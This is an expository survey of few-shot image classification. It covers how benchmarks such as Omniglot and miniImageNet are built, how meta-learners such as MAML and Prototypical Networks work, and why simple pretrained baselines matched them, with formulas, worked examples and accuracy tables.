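# Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks and What They Showed About Sample Efficiency

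## Few-shot learning, its benchmarks and the first meta-learners

Few-shot learning is the problem of learning a new task from very few examples, often between one and ten per category. The standard case is image classification, in which a system might get one photograph of each of five unfamiliar kinds of object and then have to sort more photographs into those kinds. Learning from a single example per kind is called one-shot learning. People do this easily. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) contrast a child who recognises giraffes after seeing one picture in a book with deep networks that need hundreds or thousands of examples. Few-shot learning is also useful where data are scarce. In *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018) give the examples of drug discovery, where budgets often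 limit researchers to data on few compounds, and rare animal species, which are hard to observe.

The difficulty in few-shot learning is overfitting. A neural network has many adjustable weights, and countless settings of them will classify five labelled images correctly but fail on a sixth. The five images aren't enough to pick out the settings that generalize, so the network needs other information. In practice this comes from prior data, meaning everything the system trained on before the task. A few-shot score therefore reflects both what the system learned from the examples and what it had already learned, and much of the research since 2016 is a debate about how much each contributes.

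Work on few-shot learning is older than deep learning. Larochelle (2018), in *Thoughts on Progress Made and Challenges Ahead in Few-Shot Learning*, lists studies from 2004 to 2006 by Fei-Fei Li, Michael Fink, and Evgeniy Bart and Shimon Ullman, and notes that they largely relied on hand-designed features. Later work replaced those features with deep networks and meta-learning, which means training on many small tasks so that the system gets better at learning a new one. Meta-learning dominated the benchmarks for about three years, until Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, and others found that much simpler training could perform about as well.

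### Tasks, episodes and classes

An N-way k-shot task has N classes and k labelled examples of each, so a 5-way 1-shot task has five labelled examples and a 5-way 5-shot task has 25. Random guessing scores 1/N on average, or 20 per cent with five classes. The labelled examples form the support set, and the system must then label the examples in the query set. A support set and its query set together form an episode.

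Few-shot benchmarks split a dataset by class, while ordinary machine learning splits it by image, training a network on some pictures of cats and testing it on others. Researchers train on the base classes, choose settings using a smaller group of validation classes, and use the novel classes only for testing. Within an episode, the support and query sets contain the same classes but different images. In the notation of Bertinetto and colleagues, where $C$ is a set of classes and $I$ is a set of images, a few-shot benchmark needs both $C_{\text{base}} \cap C_{\text{novel}} = \varnothing$ and $I_{\text{base}} \cap I_{\text{novel}} = \varnothing$, whereas an ordinary benchmark needs only the images to differ.

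A typical test, in the form that Chen and colleagues used, runs as follows.

1. Draw five novel classes at random.
2. Draw k images from each as the support set, with labels.
3. Draw 16 more images from each as the query set, which makes 80 queries.
4. Have the system classify the queries with the help of the support set, and record the share it gets right.
5. Discard whatever the system derived from this support set, and start again with a fresh draw. After 600 rounds, average the scores.

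The class numbers inside an episode are arbitrary. Class 3 may mean otters in one episode and violins in the next, so a network cannot do well by memorizing which label goes with which image. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a common safeguard, reassigning the labels at random after every training update.

Nearly every method starts by turning an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a simple classifier can use. The network that produces the embedding is called the backbone. In the early papers, it had only four convolutional layers and turned a handwritten character into 64 numbers and a photograph into 1,600. A good embedding puts images of the same class near one another even when the class is new. If it does so reliably, the classifier has little left to learn from the five examples.

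### Four datasets

Omniglot is a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people, for a total of 32,460 drawings. The alphabets have 14 to 55 characters each, according to *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019), and include Greek and invented scripts such as the alien one from the television series *Futurama*. The dataset also includes the pen strokes for each drawing. Its creators split the alphabets into 30 for training and 20 for testing, and set a 20-way one-shot task in which all the characters come from one alphabet.

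Most later papers used an easier version of the task. Vinyals and colleagues pooled the characters regardless of alphabet, used 1,200 for training and 423 for testing, and shrank the drawings to 28 by 28 pixels. They also rotated each drawing by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted the rotated versions as new classes, which gave 4,800 classes for training and 1,692 for testing. Characters from different alphabets are easier to tell apart than characters from the same one, as *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) points out. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, who had released the dataset, made the same complaint in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), where they reviewed three years of work on it. The complaint matters for any comparison of these scores with people's. Lake and colleagues had also published four tasks besides classification, and saw less progress on those. By 2022,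 methods were almost perfect on Omniglot and scores on it barely distinguished them, so Sun, Tu and Guyon offered a harder replacement in *OmniPrint*.

miniImageNet is the benchmark on which most of the argument took place. ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs, and running experiments on all of it was a feat of engineering in 2016. Vinyals and colleagues cut out a piece that fits in a computer's memory: 100 classes of 600 colour photographs each, at 84 by 84 pixels, with 80 classes for training and 20 for testing. Ravi and Larochelle (2017), in *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning*, then drew a different 100 classes and divided them into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Later papers adopted that division, so scores from the 2016 paper and scores from 2017 onwards do not come from the same test. (The MAML paper, discussed below, prints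 the split as 64, 12 and 24. Four other papers that use it give 64, 16 and 20.)

When classes are split at random, some test classes can closely resemble training classes. Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, give the example of miniImageNet, where "pipe organ" is a training class and "electric guitar" a test class. A network trained on organs has a head start on other musical instruments, so its test score partly reflects that head start rather than few-shot learning. Their remedy was tieredImageNet, which groups 608 ImageNet classes into 34 broad categories of 10 to 30 classes each. Each category is assigned whole to training (20 categories, 351 classes), validation (6 categories, 97 classes) or testing (8 categories, 160 classes). "Musical instrument", for example, is used only for training. Ren and colleagues deliberately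 chose test categories that vary in their similarity to the training set. "Working dog" is close to the training categories "terrier" and "hound", while "geological formation" resembles nothing in the training set.

Bertinetto and colleagues built CIFAR-FS because Omniglot had become too easy and training on miniImageNet could take several hours. They sampled it at random from CIFAR-100, an older set of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes, using the same criteria as miniImageNet. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so experiments finish quickly, and the low resolution makes the classes harder to tell apart. Because the sampling is random, CIFAR-FS shares miniImageNet's weakness that test classes can be closely related to training classes.

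### Counting the data

A 5-way 1-shot task on miniImageNet has a support set of five labelled images. Before the task begins, the network has trained on 38,400 labelled images from 64 other classes, with 600 images per class. That is 7,680 training images for each image in the support set, and the ratio is even larger on tieredImageNet.

| Dataset | Labelled images in the training classes | Labelled images in a 5-way 1-shot task | Prior images per task image |
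|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (1,200 training characters, rotations not counted) | 24,000 | 5 | 4,800 |
| miniImageNet | 38,400 | 5 | 7,680 |
| tieredImageNet | 448,695 | 5 | 89,739 |

Meta-learners train on small tasks, but they still use many labelled images. Chen and colleagues trained their one-shot meta-learners on 60,000 episodes, each with 5 support images and 80 query images. The network therefore processed 5.1 million images, but only 38,400 were distinct, so it saw each one about 133 times on average. The 64 training classes allow about 7.6 million different choices of five classes, but all of these tasks draw on one ordinary labelled dataset. Researchers also used the 16 validation classes, another 9,600 labelled images, to decide when to stop training.

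An experiment by Ren and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the prior images matter. To study learning from unlabelled images, they hid the labels of 60 per cent of miniImageNet, which left 240 labelled images per class. A Prototypical Network, one of the methods explained below, then scored 43.6 per cent on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 59.1 per cent on 5-way 5-shot tasks. The original paper on the method had reported 49.4 and 68.2 per cent with all the labels and support sets of the same size. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two groups composed their training episodes. Ren and colleagues had first tried keeping only 10 per cent of the labels, but found that too few for reasonable performance.

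"Sample efficiency" can therefore refer to three different quantities, and the same system can look frugal on one and wasteful on another.

In the few-shot literature, sample efficiency usually means how well a system performs for a given number of labelled task examples, not counting prior data. The miniImageNet learner uses five.

If we count all data, including prior data, the same learner has used 38,405 labelled images to tell five classes apart. That would be very inefficient for a single task. The case for the approach is that the learner can solve a thousand more tasks with the same backbone, which spreads the prior data over all of them.

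A system that controls a robot or plays a game gathers its own data by acting, so its data is naturally counted in moves or complete attempts. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, tested their method on simulated robots that had to run in a new direction or at a new speed. Each update to the network used 20 attempts of 200 time steps, or 4,000 actions, except in one task, where it used 40 attempts, or 8,000 actions. The robots adapted in two or three updates, much faster than robots that started from ordinary pretraining. In reinforcement learning this counted as a modest amount of experience. Every update required new attempts, whereas a method that learns from images can compute several updates from the same five examples.

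### Why train on episodes

Vinyals and colleagues rested their training procedure on one principle, "test and train conditions must match". If the test will consist of small tasks with unfamiliar classes, then training should consist of small tasks too. Instead of one long classification problem with 64 fixed answers, the network gets a stream of episodes from the base classes, each with its own support and query set. After each episode an optimiser adjusts the weights so that the query predictions, given that support set, would have been better. In symbols, the procedure looks for the weights

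$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{L}\;\mathbb{E}_{S,B}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\log P_\theta(y\mid x,S)\Big],$$

where $L$ is a random choice of classes, $S$ a support set from those classes, $B$ a batch of queries from the same classes, and $P_\theta(y\mid x,S)$ the probability the network gives to the correct label. The important part is the $S$ behind the bar. Ordinary classification rewards a network for knowing what a cat looks like. This objective rewards it for using the support set well, and an improvement there ought to carry over to classes the network has never trained on.

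The same paper has evidence for the idea and a case where it failed. Vinyals and colleagues held out 118 randomly chosen classes of full-size ImageNet and tested on 5-way 1-shot tasks. They got 87.6 per cent by comparing images using the features of a strong ordinary classifier. Training further on episodes, starting from that classifier's weights, raised this to 93.2 and nearly halved the errors, so the episodes supplied only the last part of the score. When the researchers held out all the dog breeds instead, the classifier got 59.8 per cent and the episodically trained network 58.8. They suspected that their training episodes, which mixed classes at random, gave no practice in telling similar things apart, and they suggested training on episodes of similar classes in future work. Their explanation is consistent with the matching principle, but so is a less flattering one, that the network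 does well on new classes to the extent that they pose the same sort of problem as the old ones.

Other researchers soon got better results by relaxing the match between training and test episodes. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, trained on episodes of 30 classes to prepare for tests with five. They conjectured that the harder task forces the network to make finer distinctions in its embedding. They still advised matching the number of shots, but Bertinetto and colleagues varied the shots at random during training with no loss in performance. Both groups kept training on episodes, which are small classification problems with a support set. Whether episodes were necessary at all became the central dispute of the following years.

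Bertinetto and colleagues also describe the methods in a common framework of two nested loops. In the inner loop, a base learner $\Lambda$ takes the embedded support set and produces a classifier for one episode. In the outer loop, a meta-learner adjusts the backbone across thousands of episodes so that these classifiers do well on queries. The methods differ mostly in the choice of $\Lambda$.

### Matching Networks

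In the method of Vinyals and colleagues the inner loop does no fitting at all. The support set itself acts as the classifier. For a query $\hat{x}$ and a support set of $n$ labelled images $(x_i, y_i)$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(\hat{x},x_i)\,y_i, \qquad a(\hat{x},x_i)=\frac{e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\,g(x_i))}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\,g(x_j))}}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are embedding networks, which may be the same, and $c$ is the cosine similarity, which measures from −1 to 1 how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Each label $y_i$ is a list with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The model embeds the query and all the support images, computes the similarity of the query to each support image, converts the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, and adds up the weights for each class. It predicts the class with the largest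 total. Machine-learning researchers call these weights attention. This is the older method of nearest-neighbour classification, with every neighbour counted and closer ones given more weight.

The method is quick because a new support set changes the classifier immediately at test time, without any update to the network's weights.

Because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, the formula cannot give a confident answer even with a perfect embedding. In a 5-way 1-shot task, the best case is a query that matches the correct support image exactly (similarity 1) and points directly away from the other four (similarity −1). The correct class then gets a probability of $e/(e+4e^{-1}) \approx 0.65$. In a later comparison, Chen and colleagues removed this ceiling by multiplying the similarities by a constant.

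Vinyals and colleagues added a refinement called full context embeddings, which lets the whole support set influence how the network embeds each image in it. For example, if two support images are very similar, their embeddings can emphasize what distinguishes them. The refinement had no effect on Omniglot but added about two percentage points of accuracy on miniImageNet.

### Prototypical Networks

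Snell and colleagues simplified further. They reasoned that with so little data a classifier should make the simplest assumption available, namely that each class forms one cluster in the embedding space. The centre of the cluster, or prototype, is the average of the embedded support images of that class:

$$\mathbf{c}_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S_k} f_\phi(x_i), \qquad p_\phi(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert f_\phi(x)-\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\!\big(-\lVert f_\phi(x)-\mathbf{c}_{k'}\rVert^2\big)}.$$

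Here $S_k$ is the set of support images of class $k$, $f_\phi$ is the backbone, and the double bars denote Euclidean distance. The model assigns each query to the class with the nearest prototype.

A small example shows the whole method. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, and a 2-way 2-shot task offers two cats, which the backbone places at (1, 1) and (3, 1), and two dogs, at (5, 4) and (5, 6). The cat prototype is the average, (2, 1), and the dog prototype is (5, 5). A query image lands at (3, 3). Its squared distance to the cat prototype is $1^2+2^2=5$, and to the dog prototype $2^2+2^2=8$. The probability of "cat" is

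$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5}+e^{-8}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3}}\approx 0.95.$$

If the picture shows a cat, the loss for this query is $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 3.05, and in training the optimiser would change the backbone to move such images closer to the dog images.

With the second example of each animal removed, the prototypes become the single remaining points, (1, 1) for cats and (5, 4) for dogs. The squared distances from the query are now 8 and 5, so the answer changes to "dog" with 95 per cent confidence, although the query and the backbone are unchanged. One-shot scores are lower than five-shot scores largely because a single example may be untypical. The way to make one example suffice is an embedding that places all cats at almost the same point.

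The classifier is linear in the embedding $f_\phi(x)$. Expanding the square in the formula and dropping the term that is the same for every class leaves the score $2\mathbf{c}_k\cdot f_\phi(x)-\lVert\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2$. In the two-shot example, the cat score is $18-5=13$ and the dog score is $60-50=10$, and their difference is the 3 in the exponent above. The boundary between cats and dogs is a straight line in the embedding space. All the complicated computation happens in the backbone, which the support set never alters.

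With one example per class, the prototype is just that example, so the method is equivalent to the basic form of Matching Networks when both use the same distance measure. Snell and colleagues found that Euclidean distance did much better than cosine similarity with both methods.

### MAML

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), introduced by Finn and colleagues, retrains the entire network on the support set at test time, whereas Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks leave the backbone unchanged. The retraining takes only one or a few steps of ordinary gradient descent, and meta-learning chooses initial weights from which those steps are enough.

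Before MAML, Ravi and Larochelle noticed that an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network, updates its internal memory by a formula of the same form as gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights by the rule $\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\nabla L$, where $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss grows fastest and $\alpha$ is a fixed step size. The LSTM computes its new memory as $f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde{c}_t$, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. So they trained an LSTM to update another network's weights. It could shrink old weights through $f_t$ and set a separate step size for each weight through $i_t$, and it also learned the starting weights. MAML keeps only the learned starting weights.

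For each training episode $i$, write $L_i^{S}$ for the loss on the support set and $L_i^{Q}$ for the loss on the query set. The inner step adapts the shared starting weights $\theta$ to the episode:

$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i^{S}(\theta).$$

The outer step then judges the adapted weights on the queries, and moves the starting weights so that adaptation would have turned out better, over a batch of episodes at once:

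$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{Q}(\theta_i').$$

The outer step computes the loss at the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ but updates the starting weights $\theta$. Starting weights that do poorly on every task can therefore be ideal, provided one gradient step on a task produces weights that do well on it.

Differentiating through the inner step takes a lot of computation because it involves second derivatives. By the chain rule, the gradient for one episode is $(I-\alpha\nabla^2 L_i^{S}(\theta))\,\nabla L_i^{Q}(\theta_i')$. Finn and colleagues tried leaving out the $\nabla^2$ term. On miniImageNet, this version scored 48.1 per cent on 1-shot tasks and 63.2 on 5-shot, against 48.7 and 63.1 for the full version, and the computation ran about a third faster.

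Their toy experiment with sine waves shows most clearly what such a starting point contains. Each task was to predict a curve from 5, 10 or 20 points, and every curve was a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift. After meta-learning on many such waves, the network could take points from only the left half of a new wave and draw the right half correctly. It had learned from earlier tasks that the curves repeat, which the new points alone did not show, and it used those points to identify the particular wave. A network trained on the same waves in the ordinary way, without the inner step, could not adapt to the few new points, because its training data had contained contradictory outputs for the same input.

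A method of Bertinetto and colleagues sits between retraining everything and retraining nothing. For each episode it fits only a linear classifier on top of the embedding, by ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

$$W=X^{\top}(XX^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}Y.$$

$X$ holds the embedded support images, one per row, $Y$ holds their labels, and $\lambda$ is a penalty against large weights. The miniImageNet embedding had 72,576 numbers per image, but with five support images the matrix to invert is 5 by 5. With small backbones of the same size, 10,000 one-shot episodes took 24 seconds with Prototypical Networks, 57 seconds with this method and 6 minutes 35 seconds with MAML.

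### First scores

The original papers reported the following accuracies, in per cent. The last row is a baseline that uses nearest-neighbour matching on the features of a network trained by ordinary classification on the training classes. Ravi and Larochelle produced the miniImageNet figures for this baseline and for Matching Networks, using their own split.

| Method | Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
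|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks | 98.1 | 93.8 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Ravi and Larochelle's LSTM | – | – | 43.4 | 60.6 |
| MAML | 98.7 | 95.8 | 48.7 | 63.1 |
| Prototypical Networks | 98.8 | 96.0 | 49.4 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary classifier, nearest neighbour | 80.0 | 69.5 | 41.1 | 51.0 |

In 2017 these results looked like rapid progress, and five-shot accuracy on miniImageNet did rise 13 points in about a year, from Matching Networks to Prototypical Networks. The one-shot results are harder to interpret. Prototypical Networks and basic Matching Networks are the same algorithm when each class has one example, so the six points between them must come from the distance measure, the number of classes per training episode and other details of training. MAML's one-shot figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points either way, which covers its whole difference from Prototypical Networks. When Bertinetto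 and colleagues ran Snell's published code, they got 47.4 per cent on one-shot tasks and 65.4 per cent on five-shot, two to three points below the published figures. On CIFAR-FS, their tables put MAML ahead on one-shot tasks (58.9 against 55.5) and Prototypical Networks ahead on five-shot (72.0 against 71.5), though the five-shot difference is well within the margins of error.

Language was harder. Vinyals and colleagues gave their network five sentences, each with a different word missing, and had it choose which of the five missing words completed a sixth. With one, two and three example sentences per word, the network scored 32.4, 36.1 and 38.2 per cent, where chance is 20 per cent. A language model that had trained on all the words, including the test words, scored 72.8 per cent.

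Snell and colleagues reported a nearest-neighbour baseline for an ordinary classifier of 28.9 per cent on one-shot miniImageNet, which makes every meta-learner look far superior. Finn and colleagues, citing the same paper by Ravi and Larochelle, give 28.9 as the score for fine-tuning an ordinary network and 41.1 as the score for nearest neighbours. Finn and colleagues list both methods, so the error was probably Snell's. Against the 41.1 per cent baseline, the best of the Matching Networks led a network that had never trained on an episode by two and a half points on one-shot tasks.

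## Simple baselines against meta-learners on the same benchmark

The first meta-learners had to beat an ordinary classifier that scored 41.1 per cent, which is less than such a classifier can achieve. Chen and colleagues found that earlier implementations had trained the classifier without data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring training images to make them harder to memorize. They trained the same four-layer network on miniImageNet with and without augmentation. Augmentation alone raised the classifier's 5-way 5-shot accuracy from 54.50 to 62.53 per cent, about the same as the 62.71 that MAML scored in the same tests. Its 1-shot accuracy rose from 36.35 to 42.11.

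### The baseline recipe

The simple baseline ignores episodes until the test. In the version of Chen and colleagues it runs as follows.

1. Pool all the images of the base classes and train a network to tell the classes apart, which on miniImageNet is one 64-way classification problem. They made 400 passes over the images.
2. Throw away the last layer, which computes the scores for the 64 base classes, and freeze the backbone.
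3. In each test episode, turn the support images into embeddings and fit a new linear classifier to them, with one list of weights per novel class. They took 100 gradient steps.
4. Classify the query images, then discard the classifier.

Only step 3 uses the labelled examples of the task, and it leaves the backbone alone.

Chen and colleagues also tested a variant, Baseline++, which differs in the classifier. An ordinary linear classifier scores an image for class $j$ by multiplying its embedding $f_\theta(x)$ by a list of weights $w_j$, so an embedding with large numbers in it produces large scores. Baseline++ divides out both lengths and keeps only the cosine similarity:

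$$s_j=\frac{f_\theta(x)\cdot w_j}{\lVert f_\theta(x)\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert},\qquad p(y=j\mid x)=\frac{e^{\gamma_j s_j}}{\sum_{j'}e^{\gamma_{j'} s_{j'}}},$$

where $\gamma_j$ is a scaling factor that the network learns for each class. During training on the base classes, the only way to get a high probability for the right class is to turn every image of that class towards the same $w_j$. Images of one class therefore end up close together, and $w_j$ works much like a prototype in Prototypical Networks. Chen and colleagues credit the design to earlier work by Gidaris and Komodakis and by Qi, Brown and Lowe.

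### Six methods under one protocol

The researchers compared the two baselines with Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks, MAML and Relation Networks, which replace the fixed distance measure with a small trained network. All six methods used the same optimiser, augmentation and test procedure. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracies in per cent. "Birds" is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which the researchers split into 100 base, 50 validation and 50 novel classes. In the last column, the prior data are miniImageNet and the test tasks come from CUB. ResNet-18 is a standard 18-layer network.

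| Method | miniImageNet, 4 layers | miniImageNet, ResNet-18 | Birds, 4 layers | Birds, ResNet-18 | miniImageNet to birds, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.53 | 74.27 | 64.16 | 82.85 | 65.57 |
| Baseline++ | 66.43 | 75.68 | 79.34 | 83.58 | 62.04 |
| Matching Networks | 63.48 | 68.88 | 75.29 | 84.45 | 53.07 |
| Prototypical Networks | 64.24 | 73.68 | 76.39 | 86.64 | 62.02 |
| MAML | 62.71 | 65.72 | 75.75 | 83.47 | 51.34 |
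| Relation Networks | 66.60 | 69.83 | 77.84 | 84.05 | 57.71 |

With the small network on miniImageNet, Baseline++ scored 0.17 points below the best meta-learner, well within the margin of error of about 0.7 points. On one-shot tasks, it trailed Relation Networks by one point on miniImageNet and two points on birds.

On birds, deeper backbones reduced the spread between the best and worst methods from 15 points to four. Chen and colleagues explain this by showing that deeper networks already produce similar features for images of the same class, which leaves less for a special classifier or training scheme to add. On five-shot miniImageNet, the spread grew from four points to ten because the plain baseline gained almost 12 points from the deeper network, while MAML and Relation Networks gained about three.

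Meta-learners beat the baselines on some tasks. On one-shot bird tasks with ResNet-18, Matching Networks scored 73.49 per cent, against 65.51 for the baseline and 67.02 for Baseline++. The bird tasks are also where the novel classes most resemble the base classes. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, the four meta-learners scored between 97.2 and 98.6 per cent, and the two baselines about 95. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the lack of data augmentation, which they did not use because a flipped character is no longer the same character.

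The meta-learners also generalised less well to tasks with more classes. Trained on five-class tasks, they did worse than Baseline++ on 5-shot tests with 20 classes. With ResNet-18, Baseline++ reached 50.85 per cent accuracy, Prototypical Networks 44.96 and Matching Networks 36.78.

### Trained on objects, tested on birds

The last column of the table weakened the case for meta-learning the most. The plain baseline led with 65.57 per cent, and MAML, which adapts the whole network to each task, came last with 51.34. This is the opposite of what one would expect if practice at learning new tasks matters most when the new task is unlike the old ones. Accuracy was lower than after training on birds by 17 percentage points for the baseline, 25 for Prototypical Networks and 32 for MAML.

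Chen and colleagues attributed the meta-learners' weaker results to a lack of adaptation. A meta-learner's training episodes all come from one dataset, so it practises adjusting only to small differences, whereas the baseline fits a new classifier for each task. To check this, they let the meta-learners adapt more at test time. For Matching Networks they froze the features and fitted a new classifier, as the baseline does, and for MAML they took 100 gradient steps instead of a few. Both improved considerably on the bird tasks. Extra adaptation could hurt Prototypical Networks when the base and novel classes were similar.

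A second cross-domain test gave a different result. The researchers trained on Omniglot without its Latin letters and tested on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and English letters. On one-shot tasks the meta-learners scored between 70.4 and 75.6 per cent, and the baselines scored 63.9 and 64.7. With five shots the gap nearly closed, with the meta-learners at 87.0–88.9 per cent and the baselines at 86.0 and 87.3. The bird result also came from five-shot tasks, which give a newly fitted classifier much more data than one-shot tasks do. The paper therefore supports the baseline across domains when there are several examples per class and the prior training was well augmented, but it doesn't show that meta-learners generally transfer worse.

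### Nearest neighbours with normalized features

Even fitting a classifier to the new classes turned out to be unnecessary. *SimpleShot* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) trained a network by ordinary classification, without episodes, and then assigned each query to the class with the nearest average embedding, as Prototypical Networks do. Before measuring distances, it also subtracted the average embedding of the base classes and rescaled every embedding to length one.

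The rescaling matters because ordinary classification training does not make distances between embeddings meaningful. Suppose a query is at (6, 2) and the two support images are at (3, 1) and (5, 4). The query is nearer to the second, with a squared distance of 5 against 10, but it points in exactly the same direction as the first, so its distance to the first is zero after rescaling. Subtracting the average does not change distances by itself, but it helps because it removes what all the embeddings have in common before rescaling reduces them to their directions.

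SimpleShot classifies images by nearest neighbour, without meta-learning. With a four-layer network on miniImageNet, its 5-way 1-shot accuracy was 33.17 per cent on the raw embeddings, 48.08 after rescaling them to unit length, and 49.69 when the mean embedding of the training classes was subtracted before rescaling. The network weights and the five labelled images were the same in all three cases. The last figure is close to the 49.42 that Snell and colleagues had reported for Prototypical Networks, but on five-shot tasks SimpleShot was behind, at 66.92 against 68.20. It did better with larger backbones, reaching 64.29 on one-shot tasks and 81.50 on five-shot tasks with a 121-layer DenseNet.

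Wang and colleagues compared some methods on the same backbone, a wide 28-layer network called WRN-28-10. Their method scored 63.50 and 80.33 per cent, and Prototypical Networks scored 62.60 and 79.97 in figures published by another group. FEAT, a meta-learner that adjusts the embeddings to each task, was still ahead by one or two points, with 65.10 and 81.11.

### One classification task and a logistic regression

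Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) made the strongest claim for the baseline in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification: a Good Embedding Is All You Need?* They merged all the training tasks into one classification problem over the base classes, trained a 12-layer network (ResNet-12) on it, froze the network and rescaled its embeddings to length one. For each test episode, they made five randomly altered copies of each support image and fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with off-the-shelf software.

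Their main opponent was MetaOptNet, a 2019 meta-learner that fits a support vector machine, another linear classifier, in its inner loop and trains the backbone through it. Both used the same ResNet-12. On miniImageNet the baseline scored 62.02 per cent with one shot and 79.64 with five, and MetaOptNet 62.64 and 78.63. The one-shot difference is within the margins of error of about 0.6, and the five-shot lead is one point. On tieredImageNet, where whole categories separate the training classes from the test classes, the baseline led more clearly, by 69.74 to 65.99 and by 84.41 to 81.56. (The ablation table in the same paper gives 85.23 for the last of the baseline's scores.)

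Tian and colleagues then improved the embedding by self-distillation. They trained a second network of the same design on the same images, taking half of its training signal from the true labels and half from the probabilities that the first network assigned. Those probabilities carry information that the labels lack. A white goat looks more like a brown horse than like an aeroplane, but its label is only "goat". Two rounds of self-distillation raised the miniImageNet scores to 64.82 and 82.14, ahead of MetaOptNet on both. The method uses no additional images, but it gives the backbone extra training that MetaOptNet's did not get.

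"Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification" (Tian et al., 2020) also tests whether the backbone needs labels. It trains a ResNet-50 on the miniImageNet base classes with two self-supervised methods, which learn by recognizing altered views of the same image. The better method, CMC, scored 56.10 per cent with one labelled example per new class and 73.87 per cent with five, while the same network trained with labels scored 57.56 and 73.81. Training without the 38,400 base-class labels therefore lost almost nothing in this comparison, though it still required the 38,400 images. Both networks scored well below the smaller ResNet-12, so the labelled ResNet-50 was a weak baseline.

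Meta-Dataset is a broader test of simple baselines. It combines ten image collections, including handwritten characters, fungi and traffic signs, and varies the numbers of classes and examples from episode to episode. Tian and colleagues trained on its ImageNet portion alone and compared their logistic regression, on each collection, with the best result among seven earlier methods and three backbones. Logistic regression averaged 68.02 per cent accuracy against 60.94 for those best results, and scored lower only on aircraft.

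### Learning from the test questions

Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, went the other way and adapted the whole network to each task. They appended a new classifier to a pretrained WRN-28-10 and set its starting weights to the rescaled average of the network's outputs for each class's support images, so that it was already a reasonable classifier before any fitting. Then they fine-tuned all 36 million weights with

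$$\min_\Theta\;\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}-\log p_\Theta(y\mid x)\;+\;\frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{x\in Q}H\big(p_\Theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the $N_s$ labelled support images. The second uses the $N_q$ query images without their labels, and $H$ is the entropy of the prediction, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. Minimizing this entropy pushes the network to make a confident prediction for every query.

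Transductive methods also learn from the unlabelled test inputs, which gives them information that other few-shot methods do not have. In a 5-way 1-shot episode with 15 queries per class, an ordinary learner has only the five labelled images to learn from, while a transductive one has those five and 75 unlabelled ones. A single photograph of an otter may be untypical, but 15 more unlabelled ones show where the otter images cluster, and the entropy term moves the class boundaries away from such clusters.

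On one-shot miniImageNet tasks, fine-tuning on the support set alone scored 57.73 per cent, while transductive fine-tuning, which also uses the unlabelled queries, scored 65.73. On five-shot tasks the scores were 78.17 and 78.40, so using the queries made almost no difference. The queries also helped little with a four-layer network (49.43 and 50.46), perhaps because its embeddings of novel classes do not form clusters clear enough for the method to use.

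Dhillon and colleagues defend transduction by pointing out that it works with a single query per class. When they also trained on the validation classes, their method scored 66.94 per cent in that setting, against 59.62 without transduction. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the application. Someone sorting a folder of a thousand photographs already has the unlabelled images, but a camera that must identify animals one at a time does not. The method is also slow, taking 20.8 seconds per episode where Prototypical Networks took 0.07. Dhillon and colleagues say it is not the right way to do few-shot learning and present it as a warning about the benchmarks.

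The table compares these results with MetaOptNet's on miniImageNet and tieredImageNet. All figures are 5-way accuracies in per cent, from models trained without the validation classes.

| Method | Backbone | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | tieredImageNet, 1-shot | tieredImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet | ResNet-12 | 62.64 | 78.63 | 65.99 | 81.56 |
| Tian and colleagues, logistic regression | ResNet-12 | 62.02 | 79.64 | 69.74 | 84.41 |
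| The same, with self-distillation | ResNet-12 | 64.82 | 82.14 | 71.52 | 86.03 |
| Wang and colleagues, nearest average | ResNet-18 | 62.85 | 80.02 | 69.09 | 84.58 |
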